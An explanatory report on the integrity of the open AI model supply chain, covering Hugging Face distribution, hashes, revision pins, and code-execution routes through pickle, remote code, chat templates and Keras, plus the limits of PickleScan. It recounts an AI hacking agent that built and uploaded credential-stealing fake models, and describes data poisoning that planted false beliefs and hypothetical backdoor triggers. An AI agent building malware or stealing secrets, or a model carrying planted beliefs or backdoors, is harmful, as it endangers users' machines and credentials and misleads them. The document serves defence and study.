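# Integrity of the AI model supply chain

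## How a model gets from its maker to its users

An open AI model is a set of files that anyone can download and run on their own machine. Most of the data is weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behavior. The rest is settings, a vocabulary and a few small scripts. People usually download the files from a model hub, a public site where companies, universities and private individuals publish models and datasets. Several people or organizations have often handled the files before they reach the hub. A model's supply chain is the whole route from the training data to the program that loads the weights. The chain has integrity if users get what they think they are getting.

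Hugging Face is the main hub for distributing models, and anyone with an account can publish on it. Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), reported that the site then had more than 18 million users, more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications.

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example of how a model reaches its users because Ai2 published the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished weights, far more than most makers release.

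### Training

Training starts with text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) drawn from web crawls, academic PDFs and other sources. The model's weights start as random numbers. A training program repeatedly feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Ai2, which developed Olmo 3, then trained the model on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant.

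So Ai2 fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Ai2 used worked examples of reasoning, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, code and chat. For the larger model in the family, with 32 billion weights, the whole job took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.75 million, which partly explains why most people start from somebody else's model.

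During training, the training program periodically saves the current weights to disk. Each save is called a checkpoint, and the finished model is the checkpoint the maker chose.

An outsider can't verify a model by retraining it, even with the full training procedure. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain that small variations in how the chips schedule and round their sums compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. Users can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the two copies, but a retrained model won't match the original even if everyone was honest. Inspecting the weights doesn't help either, because reading billions of numbers doesn't reveal what the model will do.

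### The repository

To publish a checkpoint, the maker writes the weights into files. The rules for writing and reading these files are called a serialization format. Ai2 used Safetensors, which stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. An older choice is pickle, Python's built-in format, which can call functions while a program reads the file.

The uploader puts the files in a repository, which is the model's folder on the hub and has an address of the form account/name. For example, OLMo 3 7B Think, the step-by-step reasoning version of Ai2's small OLMo 3 model, is at allenai/Olmo-3-7B-Think. Users downloaded it 213,187 times in one month. The uploader also writes the model card, a description that serves as the repository's front page.

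A small script called a chat template turns a conversation into the single run of text that the model reads. Ai2's template for the Think model starts with a system message that identifies the model as Olmo, built by Ai2, with knowledge up to December 2024. It then adds a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's question, and a marker that opens the model's turn. Most users never see this text, so whoever controls the template can add words to every conversation without their noticing.

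### Copies made by others

Once a model's files are published, other people start copying and altering them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by further training another model's weights, quantizing them or merging them with those of other models. A model that reuses only the design or code doesn't count. Ai2 supports fine-tuning of its *olmo 3.1 32b instruct*, whose page gives commands for starting from the final checkpoint or from intermediate ones.

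Further training can take very little data. The publisher of *nothink src o7b 20260908* trained the small Olmo base model on 11.4 million tokens, around two millionths of what Ai2 had used. The model's score on a set of competition mathematics questions rose from 24 to 38 out of 240.

Some copies leave a model's weights unchanged. The account openhubresearch hosts a mirror of the Think model in three weight files totaling 14.6 gigabytes, or about 7.3 billion numbers at two bytes each. To show that the weights are Ai2's, the account lists a hash for each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. Anyone can compute the hashes for both copies and compare them, and a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical. All three weight files match. The tokenizer file, which holds the vocabulary, does not match, and it is 3.0 megabytes in the mirror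 but 7.1 at Ai2. According to openhubresearch, the vocabulary is the same, but a different version of the software wrote it in a different layout. A mismatch can therefore have a harmless cause.

The same mirror was mislabeled for a while. Hugging Face builds its model family trees from what uploaders declare, and an uploader can list a model as an adapter, fine-tune, merge or quantized version of its parent. There is no option for an exact copy, so the hub displayed the mirror as a fine-tuned model until the uploader removed the declaration.

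Quantization stores each weight at lower precision so that the model runs on smaller machines. *Olmo 3 7B Instruct GGUF*, from an individual user, jondale, offers Ai2's small chat model this way at 4.5 gigabytes, about a third of the original size. GGUF is a format for running models locally that packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. Ai2's template checks whether the user has given the model any tools. The program that runs GGUF files handles that check differently, so jondale changed two lines of the template and showed the change on the model card.

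Quantizing changes nearly every byte of a model file, so a user can't compare hashes to check that jondale's version was made from Ai2's weights, and mostly has to trust jondale's claim that it was. Because jondale names the exact build of the conversion software, someone determined could repeat the conversion and compare the results. Quantizing also slightly changes the values of the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a quantized model often keeps the original's name although it can be measurably less accurate on tasks that need precise arithmetic.

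### Download, loading and use

A user's program downloads a model by its address. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that the program gets the latest version on the repository's main branch unless the user specifies another. The same line of code can therefore fetch different files on different days.

A revision pin is a request for one exact version of a model. It can be a branch name, a tag or a commit hash, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, but these don't all fix the version equally reliably. Ai2's example uses the revision step_1375, a checkpoint from partway through training. This is a branch name, and a repository's owner can put new files on a branch at any time. A commit hash is a fingerprint of one saved state of the whole repository, so it always refers to the same files. The card for *nothink src o7b 20260908* pins the parent model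 properly, with a 40-character commit hash that starts with 996971ef.

The pin also covers the weights, though indirectly. Weight files are too big for the version history, so the hub stores them elsewhere and leaves a pointer in their place. For one 9.95-gigabyte file of *OLMo-7B-Instruct*, an earlier Ai2 model, the pointer is 135 bytes long. The pointer contains the weight file's hash, and the commit hash covers the pointer.

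Unlike these fingerprints, a digital signature identifies the signer, or at least the signer's key. The publisher combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. On Hugging Face, the word "verified" beside a change to a repository means that the signature on that change is valid. For example, it appears beside commit d42dc9d in Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-Instruct*, which uploaded a checkpoint from step 450.

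Then a library reads the files into memory, arranges the numbers into the network that the settings describe, and starts producing text. This step can go wrong even when the weights are unmodified. openhubresearch wrote its own software for running Ai2's Olmo, and at first the model solved 12% of a sample of 25 school mathematics problems. After the developers fixed three bugs, the model solved 88% with the same weights, in line with Ai2's own figure.

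### What can go wrong

That was an accident, but people can also cause harm deliberately in three ways as a model passes from maker to user. They can distribute files that run code on the user's machine, pass off files as someone else's, or supply weights that behave differently from what the maker promised.

Malicious code distributed with a model can do damage even if no one prompts the model. Some repositories include Python files that the loading library runs if the user allows it, and a pickle file can start a program while it loads. In both cases, the program can typically read whatever the user can read, including passwords and access keys.

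*Olmo 3 7B Instruct*, a page under the account armandosds, hosts a copy of Ai2's small chat model. It reuses Ai2's model card, which still names the Allen Institute for AI as developer and gives Ai2's contact address. There is no sign of bad intent, and the license permits copying. But anyone can copy a model card, so the card doesn't prove who uploaded the model. The account name in the page's address identifies the uploader. The page also has two sets of loading instructions. Those generated by the hub fetch armandosds's files, while those in the copied card fetch Ai2's.

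Altered behavior is the hardest of the three to see. The account siddharthmb published an altered version of Olmo 3, openly labeled as a research object. Two H100 chips were enough to train it on about 160 million tokens, 4.9% of them from planted documents. The planted documents included 8,000 for each of two false beliefs, one that cakes bake at 450°F and the other an invented claim about Antarctic geology. The measured rates of belief were 65% and 82.5%, compared with 5% for the original model, and the altered model otherwise behaved mostly as before. Researchers at Anthropic have studied this method, and in their experiments the false fact also appeared in reasoning about related matters, such as how much a bakery should budget for oven maintenance.

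siddharthmb's model gives its bad baking advice to anyone who asks, so a tester who thinks to ask about cakes will find it. A backdoor is worse. It is behavior hidden in a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Imagine a coding model that writes sound programs until a request mentions a certain company, and then leaves a security hole in them. Testers who don't know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary requests and see nothing. Knowing a model's parentage can help, if the parentage is true: *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a backdoor detector by Zhong and Raghunathan that needs the weights of the base model and works less well without them.

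Passing a check for one of these failures doesn't rule out the other two, as the Olmo repositories show. *OLMo-7B-Instruct* comes from Ai2's own account, in Safetensors files, with a "verified" commit, but it is also tagged "custom_code", the hub's label for models that come with their own Python code to run. The openhubresearch mirror is not from Ai2's account, yet its weights are byte-for-byte identical to Ai2's. The model from siddharthmb is a Safetensors file from the account it appears to come from, so it passes on code and origin, but it gives baking advice that would ruin a cake.

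It is easy to read too much into the hub's own labels. On the page for the tokenizer file in Ai2's Olmo-3-7B-Instruct repository, "verified" appears beside the commit and "Safe" beside the file. "Verified" refers to a signature, and "Safe" refers to a scan for malicious content. Neither label covers how the model will behave in use.

If a matching hash shows that the files are identical to Ai2's, then the weights are exactly as trustworthy as Ai2's, but users still need a reason to trust Ai2's. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a checkpoint with a backdoor. The hash and the signed records of how the model was made are still correct, because the real publisher's own systems produced them.

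## The fake Llama model of November 2026 and the ways a model can run code

On November 24, 2026, a new account on Hugging Face published a repository named llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The name suggested a fine-tuned version of one of Meta's small Llama models, but the repository contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys instead of real weights. Loading the "model" could run that program. The security company JFrog found the repository and published a report the same day, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes.

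JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool operated by a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person who was directing the agent.

### What the program took and where it sent it

The stealer was most dangerous on servers. Server software commonly receives passwords and keys through environment variables, which are named settings that a program gets when it starts. Model-serving software often runs in a container, a sealed-off bundle of a program and everything it needs. The stealer read its own environment variables and those of the container's first process. It also took the token that identifies a container to Kubernetes, the software many companies use to run containers across a group of machines. Depending on the token's permissions, a thief could use it to reach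 other parts of the group. The stealer also listed the machine's running processes, disks, network routes and graphics chips.

Stolen data usually goes to a server that the attacker runs, which gives defenders an address to look for and block. This program instead uploaded the data to Hugging Face. It contained a write token for the attacker's own account and used the hub's normal upload interface to add the data to the attacker's repository as a new file. On the network, this looks like routine traffic between a model server and Hugging Face. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator was already storing stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets in April.

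Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, which became the first that the program stole secrets from. The program posted them to Hugging Face, including an OpenAI key, database credentials and the agent's list of tasks. JFrog learned from these that the agent was also running a phishing server and a pool of relays that route traffic through home internet connections.

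The agent then published nine malformed repositories to probe how a piece of loading software handled them. Five hours after the first attempt, the same account, now renamed, published a second fake model, mistral-7b-utterance. It had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Its code looked for model folders, the hub's download cache and the settings of particular database and messaging software. This combination suggests the attacker was targeting one specific model-serving platform.

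Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The two places meant to receive stolen data were empty, so JFrog knows of no victim other than the agent.

The first fake model could start its code through pickle files, Python files or a chat template. Each exploits a different part of the loading process.

### Pickle

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple machine inside Python. The machine keeps its values in a stack, adding and removing them at the top. Most of the instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gather several values into a list. But some Python objects can't be described as numbers and text, and Python can rebuild them only by calling a function. So pickle also has one instruction that imports a function from any Python module, and another that calls it.

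A complete pickle that prints the word "hello" needs six instructions and, in the oldest version of the format, 27 bytes:

| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Finds the function `print` among Python's built-in functions | `print` |
| MARK | Puts down a marker | `print`, marker |
| UNICODE | Adds the text "hello" | `print`, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a list of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
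| REDUCE | Calls `print` with those arguments | `None` |
| STOP | Returns the top value to the program that is loading the file | empty |

The fifth instruction prints the word on the screen while the file is still loading. The program that loaded the file gets back `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because that is what `print` returns. An attacker can instead write instructions that discard the result of the call and then build a working model, so the user sees nothing odd.

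Pickle works as its designers intended here. The same two instructions that call `print` can call almost any function Python can import, including the ones that start other programs. Being careful with a model after loading it doesn't help much, because the code has already run.

Security researchers were warning about this long before anyone shared language models. In 2011, Marco Slaviero of the security company SensePost gave a Black Hat conference talk, *Sour Pickles*, on writing attacks in pickle's own instructions. Nelson Elhage published a blog post on exploiting pickle the same year. At the time, the obvious targets were web services that accepted pickled data from visitors. PyTorch, now the most widely used library for training neural networks, later adopted pickle for its standard save function. Researchers got used to loading checkpoints from people they didn't know, even if they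 would never have run a program from the same source.

By 2024, the old warning had come true on Hugging Face. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* recounts that JFrog scanned the hub's models for known attacks that year and flagged about 100. One, named goober2, abused pickle. Around 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. A firewall that blocks only incoming traffic doesn't stop this, because the victim's machine makes the connection. About 95% of the flagged models were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras models. JFrog thought that other security researchers might have uploaded some of them, so they weren't necessarily all attacks, but a researcher's model that opens a reverse shell still does so on the machine of whoever loads it.

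Malicious pickles also turn up outside model hubs. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* describes two packages on PyPI, the main public site for Python software, whose names imitated Alibaba's cloud service. Each loaded a PyTorch model file with hidden code that collected information about the machine and sent it away. A reviewer who read only the package's Python code would have seen it load a model, which is normal for an AI package.

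The fake Llama model carried its stealer in two pickle files, one of them in PyTorch's older layout. Neither file works against PyTorch 2.6 or later with default settings, because the restricted loader lets a model file call only functions on an approved list. This was the one route of the three that most users had already blocked.

### Remote code

Switching from pickle to a data-only format such as Safetensors removes the instructions from the weight files, but some program still has to do the arithmetic with the weights. Hugging Face's transformers library, the usual software for loading language models, contains that program for hundreds of common designs. When researchers invent a new design, the library doesn't have the code yet. As Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, the researchers must then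 supply Python files along with the weights, or every user would have to write the code from scratch.

The transformers library first reads a settings file named config.json, which lists things like the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. An entry named `auto_map` can direct the library to Python files in the same repository and to the classes in them that build the model. The library then downloads and imports those files. Importing a Python file runs its code, so an attacker's code can run before the library reads any weights. The repository for DeepSeek-R1, a legitimate Chinese reasoning model, has Python files of this kind, and so did the one for llama-3.2-1b-tuned.

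The user's protection is a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. While it is off, the library is supposed to refuse to run Python files from a repository. Turning it on gives those files the same access as the user's own programs. There is no narrower permission, such as one that lets the code define layers but not open a network connection.

Many people misunderstand the setting anyway. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions about it and its equivalent in PyTorch. Some developers believed that it only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning a revision. ThreatRoundup advises reading a model's Python files before allowing them to run, then pinning the exact commit so that the code can't change afterward.

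### How common custom code is

The same study is the first large measurement of how much custom loading code there is. Siddiq and colleagues collected the file lists of every repository on the model hubs Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. On the three large hubs, they counted a repository as having custom code if it had the custom-code tag or a file with a name that loading libraries look for. OpenMMLab has its own loading library, so they included everything on it.

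| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Of those, flagged by Bandit | Automated or human check on uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | 7.70% | Automated scans |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | 31.92% | None documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | 6.73% | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | 75.00% | Maintainers review each contribution |
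| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | 46.15% | None documented |

That makes 46,097 repositories, a small share of the total but too many for anyone to read. On Hugging Face, the number of such repositories created each month rose from fewer than a hundred in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3.

A repository often contains Python files that aren't used to load the model, such as old training scripts. The researchers therefore traced which files the loading process can reach. This cut the number of files from 128,487 to 67,009. They scanned the remaining files with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which check for insecure programming, and YARA, which checks for known signs of malware.

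The results do not show that there are tens of thousands of dangerous models. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's individual findings concerned the use of `assert` statements, which is sloppy in some settings and usually harmless. Over 98% of CodeQL's alerts there were for code that compares secrets in a way that could leak them through timing. Some of these alerts may be mistaken, because security programs tend to treat a variable named "token" as a password, and language-model code often uses the word for a unit of text. YARA matched files in 2,562 repositories, but 83% of the matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. Siddiq and colleagues don't read the matches as clear evidence of malware.

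Semgrep's results are more worrying. It flagged 1,691 of the Hugging Face repositories, and the most common weakness, with 1,737 findings, was unsafe loading of data, mostly through pickle. So a user who allows a model's Python files to run may also be letting them open a pickle, and this time the restricted loader may not block it.

The researchers also tried PickleScan and three other scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses, and none reported anything in the code that runs at loading time. These scanners mainly inspect model files, not the Python code beside them. That is probably why mistral-7b-utterance, which had no model files, passed without a warning. As of October 2025, none of the five hubs ran custom code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access.

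The study counts repositories, not downloads, so DeepSeek-R1 and an abandoned student project have equal weight. It measures how many places an attacker could hide code, but not how often attackers have done so.

### Chat templates

The third route in the fake Llama model was its chat template. Most chat templates are written in Jinja, a template language that web developers have long used to fill web pages with data. A Jinja template is mostly plain text, with expressions in double braces that Jinja replaces with their results. For example, `{{ 7*7 }}` becomes `49`.

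Jinja expressions can read the attributes of Python objects. A piece of text is linked to its type, and that type is linked to more general types. By following enough of these links, a template can reach functions that open files or start programs, without importing anything. Web developers know this attack as template injection. It used to require tricking a website into treating a visitor's input as a template. With AI models, that trick is unnecessary because users download the template along with the model.

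Unlike the other two routes, a template runs when the software turns a conversation into text for the model, so malicious code in it may not run until the first question arrives. This can happen even if the weights are in a safe format, because the template is not part of the weights.

Jinja's developers provide a sandboxed version of the renderer as a remedy. The sandbox checks each attribute before the template reads it and each function before the template calls it. It blocks attributes whose names start with an underscore, because these link harmless objects to the rest of Python. A chat template doesn't need them to loop over the messages, check who wrote each one and join text, so it can still do its job inside the sandbox.

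The transformers library renders chat templates in the sandbox, and ThreatRoundup reports that this stops the fake Llama model's template, even though it contained attempts to escape. Some model servers render templates with plain Jinja, without this protection. The sandbox also needs to be kept up to date, because Jinja's developers closed ways around it in December 2024 and March 2025. It does not stop a template that runs no forbidden code but adds instructions to the text that the model reads.

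### Keras layers and files that name functions

The Keras models in JFrog's 2024 scan were made with an older library for building neural networks. Keras describes a model as a series of layers, most of them standard. For anything unusual, a developer can put any Python function in a Lambda layer. When Keras saved such a model, it stored the function's compiled code in the file, and when somebody else loaded the model, Keras rebuilt the function and could run it. This created a risk similar to pickle's, even though the format doesn't use pickle. Newer versions have a safe mode, on by default, that stops Keras from rebuilding such functions.

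Safe mode itself had a flaw. A Keras file contains a settings file that names the Python module and class used to build each layer. Before version 3.9, released in 2025, an attacker could edit the settings to name a function unrelated to layers and its arguments, and Keras would call that function even with safe mode on. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-1550 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

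The same pattern appears wherever a settings file can name a function. Hydra, a configuration library popular with machine-learning researchers, allows this by design. Its `_target_` setting names the function to call, and the settings next to it are the arguments. This is convenient for a researcher's own experiments, but if the settings file comes from a stranger's repository, the stranger chooses the function. Datasets also have settings files, and according to Elastic, untrusted dataset settings were the way into Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026.

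### Code that ran without consent

In 2026, researchers found that users of two of Hugging Face's own libraries could end up running an attacker's code even if they took reasonable precautions such as using Safetensors, keeping `trust_remote_code` off and rendering templates in the sandbox.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the first case, CVE-2026-4372. It involved attention kernels, which are small, fast routines for the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Transformers can download these kernels from the hub as Python packages. A private setting in the library determines which kernel to use. If its value had the form account/name, the library treated it as the address of a kernel on the hub, downloaded the package and imported it.

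When transformers read a model's config.json, it copied every field into its own settings, including private ones that an outsider shouldn't be able to change. The developers had made the library discard the public version of the kernel setting when reading a file and remove the private version when writing one, but it still accepted the private version when reading. One extra line in config.json could therefore make the library fetch and run a stranger's code without warning, even with `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security demonstrated this by making an ordinary model-loading command play a YouTube video.

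Pluto Security reported the flaw in February 2026, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on March 4. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the library now stops such values in downloaded settings from reaching the kernel loader and asks for the user's consent before loading a kernel from an untrusted source. A config.json that contains the private setting `_attn_implementation_internal` is a warning sign, and people who kept old downloads can search them for it.

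Sources differ on how many people were exposed. The flaw's catalogue entry, in GCVE (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security traced the faulty code to version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, and counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions before the fix. That number greatly overstates the danger, because the attack worked only if the optional kernels package was also present, and that package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Neither figure is the number of people exposed, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto Security argues that the machines with the kernels package are the ones worth attacking, because they are GPU servers with cloud credentials. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

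The second case concerned Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, which has around 7 million downloads a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) found that the library checked for custom code and loaded it in separate steps. A download function checked the repository for custom code and stopped if it found any that the user hadn't allowed. Later, a separate function checked the downloaded files again, independently selected which code to load and ran it. An attacker only had to make the second function find custom code that the first had missed.

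One way to do this was to name a file None.py. Users can give Diffusers the name of a custom pipeline, the Python code that ties an image model's parts together. If the user gave no name, the second function added `.py` to Python's `None` and looked for a file with that name. The first function didn't, so a repository containing None.py passed the check, and the library then ran the file. The attacker could also make the file return a working image generator, so the user got pictures as expected.

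Another way to run code was to change the repository between two requests. The first function fetched and checked the settings file, then fetched everything else in a second request. Unless the user had pinned a revision, each request fetched the newest version. If the repository's owner changed the settings between the requests, the user received unchecked code. In tests the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds. That is too short to target a particular user, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly make and undo the change and occasionally catch someone downloading the model for the first time. The GCVE (2026) entry for this flaw shows that in July the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of a proof of concept but no actual attacks.

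Vancir, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, reported three more variants. OSV's advisory for them, *CVE-2026-44513*, gives the same cause: the check was in the download step, which some ways of loading a model skipped. For instance, if the model was already on the user's disk, the library downloaded nothing and so checked nothing. Two of the three variants work only if the victim enters the address of the attacker's repository as the source of the pipeline code. People do copy commands from web pages, but this requires more of the victim than loading a model.

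Zaban and Shani reported the two flaws they had found on March 19, and Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, on April 30. The new version moves the check to the point where the library loads the code, so that no route can bypass it.

They also found a related problem in transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged. It affects people who do turn on `trust_remote_code`. In some cases the library read the settings from one version of the repository and then fetched the Python files from a newer one, if the owner had published one in the meantime. Transformers prints a warning when this happens but still runs the new files, which the user had not agreed to run. Pinning the revision prevents the mismatch.

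After the Diffusers findings, the remaining defense is to limit what a model's code can reach if it runs. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) recommends trying out strangers' models in an isolated environment and keeping long-lived passwords and keys off the machines that load them. Such a machine would have held little for the fake Llama model to steal. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), Jeremy Powell, head of information security at the software company Sumo Logic, mentions another measure, egress control, which limits where a server can send data.

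The simplest form of egress control, a list of approved sites, would not have stopped the data theft in the November campaign. A server that downloads models has to be able to contact Hugging Face, which is where the stolen data went. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it. To enforce this, a company has to route the traffic through a machine that can decrypt it, because encrypted uploads and downloads go to the same address.

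## PickleScan and the limits of scanning model files

Hugging Face also tries to catch malicious files before anyone loads them. Its best-known tool for this is PickleScan, an open-source model scanner that runs whenever someone uploads a pickle file.

A pickle file can call a function only after importing it by name, so anyone can read the names in the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that reads a file's instructions without running them and collects the imports, which the hub displays beside the file. For the 27-byte pickle that prints "hello", the list would have one entry, `print`.

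PickleScan compares the names with a list of functions known to be dangerous and a list of functions known to be safe. The dangerous list includes `os.system`, which runs a command on the user's machine. Many functions are on neither list. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, point out that the user must then decide, often without knowing enough about security to do so. Hugging Face maintains its lists on a best-effort basis and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

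### What the scanner misses

A list of dangerous functions is never complete, because anyone can write a Python library and many libraries have a harmless-sounding function that runs commands internally. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. OSV's *CVE-2026-3490* (2026) describes a single function missing from PickleScan's list that gave attackers a way to reach every function on the list. Version 1.0.4 closed the gap.

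Even a complete list wouldn't solve the problem, because PickleScan and PyTorch can read the same file differently. As JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) explains, scanning works only if PickleScan interprets a file exactly as PyTorch does. A PyTorch model file is usually a ZIP archive with a pickle inside, but PyTorch also accepts other layouts and some damaged archives, which makes an exact match hard to guarantee. If PickleScan stops with an error on a file that PyTorch would load, malicious code in that file can go undetected.

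On February 6, 2025, the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding two malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited such a difference, using a technique it named nullifAI. Both models opened a reverse shell, and Hugging Face had marked neither as unsafe. The attacker had put the malicious instructions at the start of the pickle and broken the file shortly after them. A loader carries out instructions as it reads them, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the damage and failed. PickleScan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it reported an error but no threat.

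ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless pickles, one intact and one broken, that differed by one byte. Both created a text file when loaded. PickleScan warned about the intact pickle but found nothing dangerous in the broken one.

The attacker had also compressed the two models with 7z instead of ZIP, and ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why the hub's scan missed them. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, a news report on the discovery, PickleScan apparently didn't recognize the file as a pickle. But PyTorch's standard loading function can't open 7z files, so a victim would have had to unpack the model first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than an attack on anyone in particular. It reported them on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to handle broken files.

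Researchers found more flaws in PickleScan that year. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four, which the tool's developer had fixed by version 0.0.23. JFrog reported three more in June, and the developer fixed them in September. Of these seven flaws, two were gaps in the list and five were differences between how PickleScan and PyTorch read a file. Liu and colleagues tested four scanners, and even the best missed 89% of one large group of attacks.

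JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in pointing out PickleScan's failings, but companies can follow some of its advice without buying its product. It recommends that a company remove a model if the scan fails for any reason, rather than treat the error as a clean result.

### Why people still use pickle

According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options for pickle files: ban the format, do nothing, or make it as safe as possible with security checks. It chose the security checks.

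A ban on pickle files would have broken a large part of the hub. In March 2025, *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 16,661 repositories that each had at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. The repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month in total and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

Developers still use pickle partly because they are used to PyTorch's standard save function. Unlike Safetensors, pickle can also store a model that is more than a set of numbers, and converting an old model to a new format can cause problems. People who convert a model often leave the pickle copy in the repository for older software, so the risk remains.

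Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 44.9% from Kellas and colleagues, who counted popular repositories of any age rather than only new ones. The most likely explanation for the gap is that most new models use other formats and the old pickle files are still there. Even among the new repositories, OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM have published pickle files, and the most popular one has 7.2 million downloads a month.

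### Loaders that allow only approved functions

PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, rejects any file that references a function outside a short list of those PyTorch models normally need. It therefore doesn't have to determine whether a file is malicious. Because the same program checks and loads the file, an attacker can't exploit a difference between how a scanner reads the file and how the loader does. PyTorch's developers introduced it in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

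Many legitimate models need functions that aren't on the loader's approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models and found that the loader would reject at least one file in 219 of them (15.4%). Users had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the forbidden functions came from widely used libraries such as NumPy. Users can add functions to the list but have to work out alone which ones are safe.

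Some library developers respond by turning off the restricted loader. For example, the flair library disables it to load ner-english-fast, a model that finds names in English text and has had more than a million downloads. The model needs functions outside PyTorch's list. Users then rely again on Hugging Face's scanner, which flags some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues established that the model is harmless by reading its instructions and flair's source code, which few users would do.

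The approved list isn't a complete defense even when it is on. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an attack that had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners and also passed the weights-only loader.

PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, uses a separate list of approved functions for each library. It builds this list by analyzing the library's source code to find which types of object its models contain, including nested objects, and which functions Python needs to rebuild them. When a user loads a model made with that library, PickleBall allows only those functions. The user doesn't have to write the list, and a flair model can use flair's own functions without gaining access to `os.system`.

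Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some constructed. It loaded 79.8% of the harmless models and blocked all the malicious ones. The best existing restricted loader loaded 22% fewer harmless models. But PickleBall refused 51 harmless models, and Qin and colleagues note that 36 of these belonged to YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. A user who needs one of them will be tempted to switch the protection off, as flair's developers did.

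The perfect score against malicious models also needs a small correction. Qin and colleagues inspected one of the 84 files and found nothing malicious in it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, reached the same conclusion and explain that PickleBall blocked the file because PickleBall had no approved list for the library involved. Blocking files in such cases is useful against unknown attacks, but here it stopped a harmless model. Kellas and colleagues also acknowledge that an approved list cannot rule out an attack that combines approved functions in a harmful way.

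### Looking at what the file does

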